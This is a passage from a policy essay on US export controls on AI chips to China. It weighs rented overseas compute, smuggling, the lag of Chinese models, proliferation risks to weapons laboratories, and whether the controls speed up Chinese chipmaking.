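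*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the technology newsletter ChinaTalk, similarly estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing power in November 2026. Their share of what China could use to train the most advanced models was higher, at about a third, because Chinese companies rent chips in large clusters, while many of the chips they own are scattered. Of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, 94% is at three sites in Johor, Malaysia, so BIS can have a large effect by monitoring a few sites.

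These totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's earlier *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated only 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Chinese companies may also rent a great deal of computing power inside the United States, where the November rule does not apply. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add over 60% to China's computing power, but this is a scenario rather than a measurement.

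Even so, the controls have kept a lot of computing power from China. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in South-East Asia, according to ChinaTalk, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Those chips would have roughly equalled everything Chinese companies were already renting. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for AI training as China. Export controls cannot explain all of that gap, because American companies also have far more to spend. Private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's, according to Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by The Next Web (2026).

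### What has happened to Chinese models?

A 16-fold gap in computing power has produced a much smaller gap in models. Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap seems to be narrowing. NDTV reports that the UK AI Security Institute estimates it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In Stanford's index, the performance difference between the two countries' best models had fallen to 2.7% by April 2026.

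The size of the gap between Chinese and American models does not show what the controls have done, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited Nvidia chips. They might be level with American ones or ahead of them. Critics nevertheless conclude that the controls have failed or soon will. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, and that smuggling, which has undermined them, is only part of the reason.

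Supporters of the controls say that Chinese developers kept up by getting round them. Anthropic, which wants stricter controls, calls the existing ones "incredibly successful" and attributes China's progress to talent, loopholes and large-scale distillation of American models. If that is right, closing the loopholes should widen the gap between American and Chinese models.

In January 2025, Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the compute-governance paper with Sastry and others, said in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that controls affect the long-term supply of chips and don't immediately stop anyone from training a model. At the time, a leading model needed around 20,000 chips, which a Chinese company could still find. He expected the gap to widen if future models needed millions. He also thought China might run short of chips for serving users before it ran short of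 chips for training.

Something like this shortage appeared in 2026. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released Kimi K3 in July, and in October it apologised for limiting use of the next version. In November DeepSeek restricted its chatbot to free up chips for training. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Kyle Chan, who testified to the House committee on competition with China, blamed both the controls and the limited capital of Chinese start-ups.

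Developers became more pessimistic after the November rule. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the new restrictions on chips and distillation amounted to a short-term "total lockdown". Zhang Yi, who runs a technology research firm, expected acute pressure on training large language models. But the founder of an education company said firms that only build AI into their products had noticed very little.

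A Hindustan Times columnist cites a Reuters report that the tougher chip and distillation controls were visibly slowing Chinese progress within weeks. It is too early to tell how much they have slowed it. A developer can lose a data-centre contract in a few weeks, but a weaker model would appear only months later, and the developer may have found other chips by then.

ChinaTalk's headline estimate is that, by the end of 2028, the rule would set back China's capacity for training frontier models by six months. In its model, each tenth of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops adds a little over a month to the delay. ChinaTalk expects the delay in the models themselves to be shorter, because Chinese developers can copy methods, distil American models or steal weights. The estimate depends on enforcement, on how BIS interprets the exemption for recommender systems, and on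 whether Chinese companies find new intermediaries. Some are already looking for data centres in the United States and Europe that they could use through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

### A laboratory needs far fewer chips than an industry

A delay of six months would matter to a company that competes with OpenAI, but a weapons programme might not experience it at all.

Suppose a Chinese military laboratory wants 300 H100s. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, these could do the computation for the genome model Evo 2 in about seven months, or fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 in about three days. If smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, the laboratory would need one in 2,200 of them. Even if American investigators had stopped 95% of the smuggling, about 33,000 would have got through, over a hundred times what the laboratory wanted but too few for a company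 that needs 50,000 to train its next model. A partly effective control can therefore slow an entire industry without stopping the military user that BIS worries about most.

Chinese research institutions also buy export-restricted chips in small numbers. C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified purchases of 56 such chips, worth $1.7 million, by these institutions between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Some of the buyers had ties to China's defence and intelligence sectors.

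Those ties can be remote, and the projects can have little to do with weapons. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists a state institute that awarded a contract for four A100s for a communications management platform, and a maritime university that wanted two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so the real number is probably higher. Together with the cases of the blacklisted nuclear weapons laboratory and the PLA unit that wanted sixteen H100s, these records show that such users look for restricted chips and sometimes get them. They don't show whether the users got enough chips, how much time they lost, or how many gave up.

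#### Does scarcity make diversion more expensive?

Supporters of the controls can reply that scarcity makes every diverted chip more expensive, including those that go to the military. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. The appliance company's order cost $50,000 per chip, including servers. At that price, the laboratory would pay $15 million for its 300 chips, including a smuggling premium of $5 million to $7.5 million. A government that wants the work done can easily afford this. A company buying 50,000 chips would pay a premium of at least $800 million.

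In September 2024 the Financial Times reported, in an article that CNAS cites, that Nvidia's chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States.

The reply is stronger if it includes difficulties other than expense. Nvidia says that it does not support or repair restricted products in China, so a laboratory has to deal with failures without the company's help. It also has to trust middlemen, any of whom might talk to American investigators. And when chips are scarce, those that a ministry takes for the army leave fewer for companies like DeepSeek. The Chinese government evidently takes the shortage seriously. Officials cited by Buckley and Barnes in *China’s spies set sights on AI chips years before Nvidia scandal* say that its Ministry of State Security has set up a team to help companies acquire or smuggle chips.

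The controls probably affect military intelligence more than weapons laboratories, because the PLA depends on commercial developers for its models and would need many chips to run AI agents in large numbers. On current evidence, the controls might leave the PLA with models a few months older than it would otherwise have.

### Is proliferation a pretext?

If the controls work better against an industry than against a weapons laboratory, the industry may have been the target. Critics can cite a speech that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, gave in September 2022, three weeks before BIS announced the first chip controls. He said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips, and that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

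Officials and executives still talk this way. When prosecutors announced the Hao Global case in December 2025, the US attorney called the chips "integral to modern military applications" but also said that whoever controls AI technology "will control the future". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" so that they could slow down for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough and getting no clear answer. A lead can always be larger, whereas a proliferation control normally has a goal that officials could reach, such as keeping a state from building a weapon.

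The H200 decision, with its cap tied to American demand, is even harder to explain as a non-proliferation measure. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to China. The Justice Department announced its smuggling case the same day, according to The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026), and the smuggled goods included H200s. The Institute for Progress, which opposed the sales, called them a substantial departure from the policy of denying powerful chips to rivals. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that allowing H200 sales while Congress moved to restrict cloud access sent "mixed signals" about what the United States was trying to achieve.

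China's Ministry of Commerce called the November rule an abuse of export controls. Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues instead that the United States is safer if China depends on American technology than if it builds its own. Both have obvious interests. China wants the chips, and Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware, told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from the Chinese data-centre market.

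#### What defenders answer

One answer from defenders of the controls is that a lead in AI is itself a matter of security, because the same models serve hospitals and armies. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls were always mainly about advanced AI systems rather than semiconductors. The Hindustan Times leader that reported the Institute for Progress's estimate rejects a "crude protectionist purpose". Its stated aims are to keep an authoritarian government from taking the lead in a technology with serious military uses, and to leave the United States room to slow its own research if AI becomes dangerous.

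The controls also make little sense as protection for American chipmakers, since they have shut Nvidia out of most of a very large market. They could still benefit American AI developers such as Anthropic, whose Chinese competitors have to train with fewer chips.

"Pretext" is too strong a word, because BIS has publicly stated its other aims since 2022. But those broader aims explain the design of the controls better than the narrow one does. Controls directed only at weapons would focus more on small biological models and Pakistan, and less on how many chips a Chinese start-up rents in Johor.

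### Why is there no suppliers' group for chips?

Nuclear exporters coordinate through the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which has 48 member governments, including China since 2004. They work from common lists of controlled items. If one member refuses to export a dual-use item, the others agree to consult it before they approve essentially the same sale, so a weapons programme cannot simply go to another supplier after a refusal.

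AI chips have no such group. The Wassenaar Arrangement comes closest, but its members decide by consensus, so Russia, a member, can block decisions. The United States has instead claimed jurisdiction over foreign-made goods and pressured a few allies. The Dutch government, for example, has never let ASML sell its most advanced lithography machines to China.

The controls work as long as so few companies make the chips and the chipmaking machines, but they work less well once the chips have left the factory. Other governments have no common duty to check who uses the chips, so BIS depends on their goodwill. Singapore's police accompanied BIS agents on their visit to Megaspeed in June 2025. But in February 2025, Singapore had charged three men over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips with fraud rather than export violations. Selling export-controlled chips inside China is not illegal,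 according to Epoch AI. An Iranian or North Korean buyer with contacts there could therefore use the same market as a Chinese start-up.

A group like the nuclear one is impossible when its most important potential member is also the main target, as a supporter of the controls would point out. But this also shows that the controls have a different purpose from the nuclear group. China joined the nuclear group because it too prefers that other countries don't acquire nuclear weapons. It could perhaps accept a similar agreement to keep AI-designed pathogens from terrorists, but it will not help the United States keep a lead over China.

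### Do the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

The most common economic objection is that the controls give China's chip industry the customers its own government could not. Chinese AI companies prefer Nvidia's chips, so Chinese chipmakers used to struggle to find buyers. Now they "have the whole Chinese market", the economist Haishi Li says in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026). In one forecast, Nvidia's share of that market falls from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.1 million high-end AI chips in 2026, more than twice as many as the year before.

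Chinese developers have begun to train on these chips. DeepSeek is using Huawei's chips for its next flagship model, V5, and Alibaba says it is training the next Qwen models on its own chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) adds that scarcity probably encouraged the efficient methods that made Chinese open-weight models popular. It describes the link between the controls and faster Chinese chip production as a correlation, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

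Counting chips also overstates China's output of computing power, because most Chinese chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, limits Huawei's output. With only Chinese-made memory, that output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to examine Huawei's flagship site in Inner Mongolia and put its computing power at about 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

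Other analysts are more optimistic about China. SemiAnalysis calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's processor dies a year if they made nothing else, but the dies are of little use for AI without the memory. Jensen Huang has said that China is "right behind us", but Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI disagree, partly because China's leading developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

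Selling more chips to China probably would not have kept it dependent either. After the United States again allowed sales of Nvidia's weaker H20 chip in July 2025, the Chinese government restricted imports of it. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, says that Chinese leaders have already decided to steal the technology, build it or both. The controls may have brought forward investments that China would have made anyway, but export restrictions on chipmaking machines delay the results. The delay is probably the larger effect for the next few years, but it is unclear whether that will still be true in the 2030s.

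Closing the data centres abroad has another drawback. While Chinese companies rented American chips in Malaysia, the United States could see some of what they were doing and could threaten to cut them off. It loses both advantages when a Chinese company moves its training to Huawei chips at home. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left cloud access open partly to keep these advantages.

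The proliferation argument depends less on how Huawei competes with Nvidia than on how many chips one laboratory needs. Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. That is far too few for China's AI industry, but a weapons laboratory that wanted 1,000 would need only one in every 750. The Chinese government could give the laboratory priority over commercial customers. No American exporter or foreign cloud provider would be involved, and BIS would probably never learn of the order.
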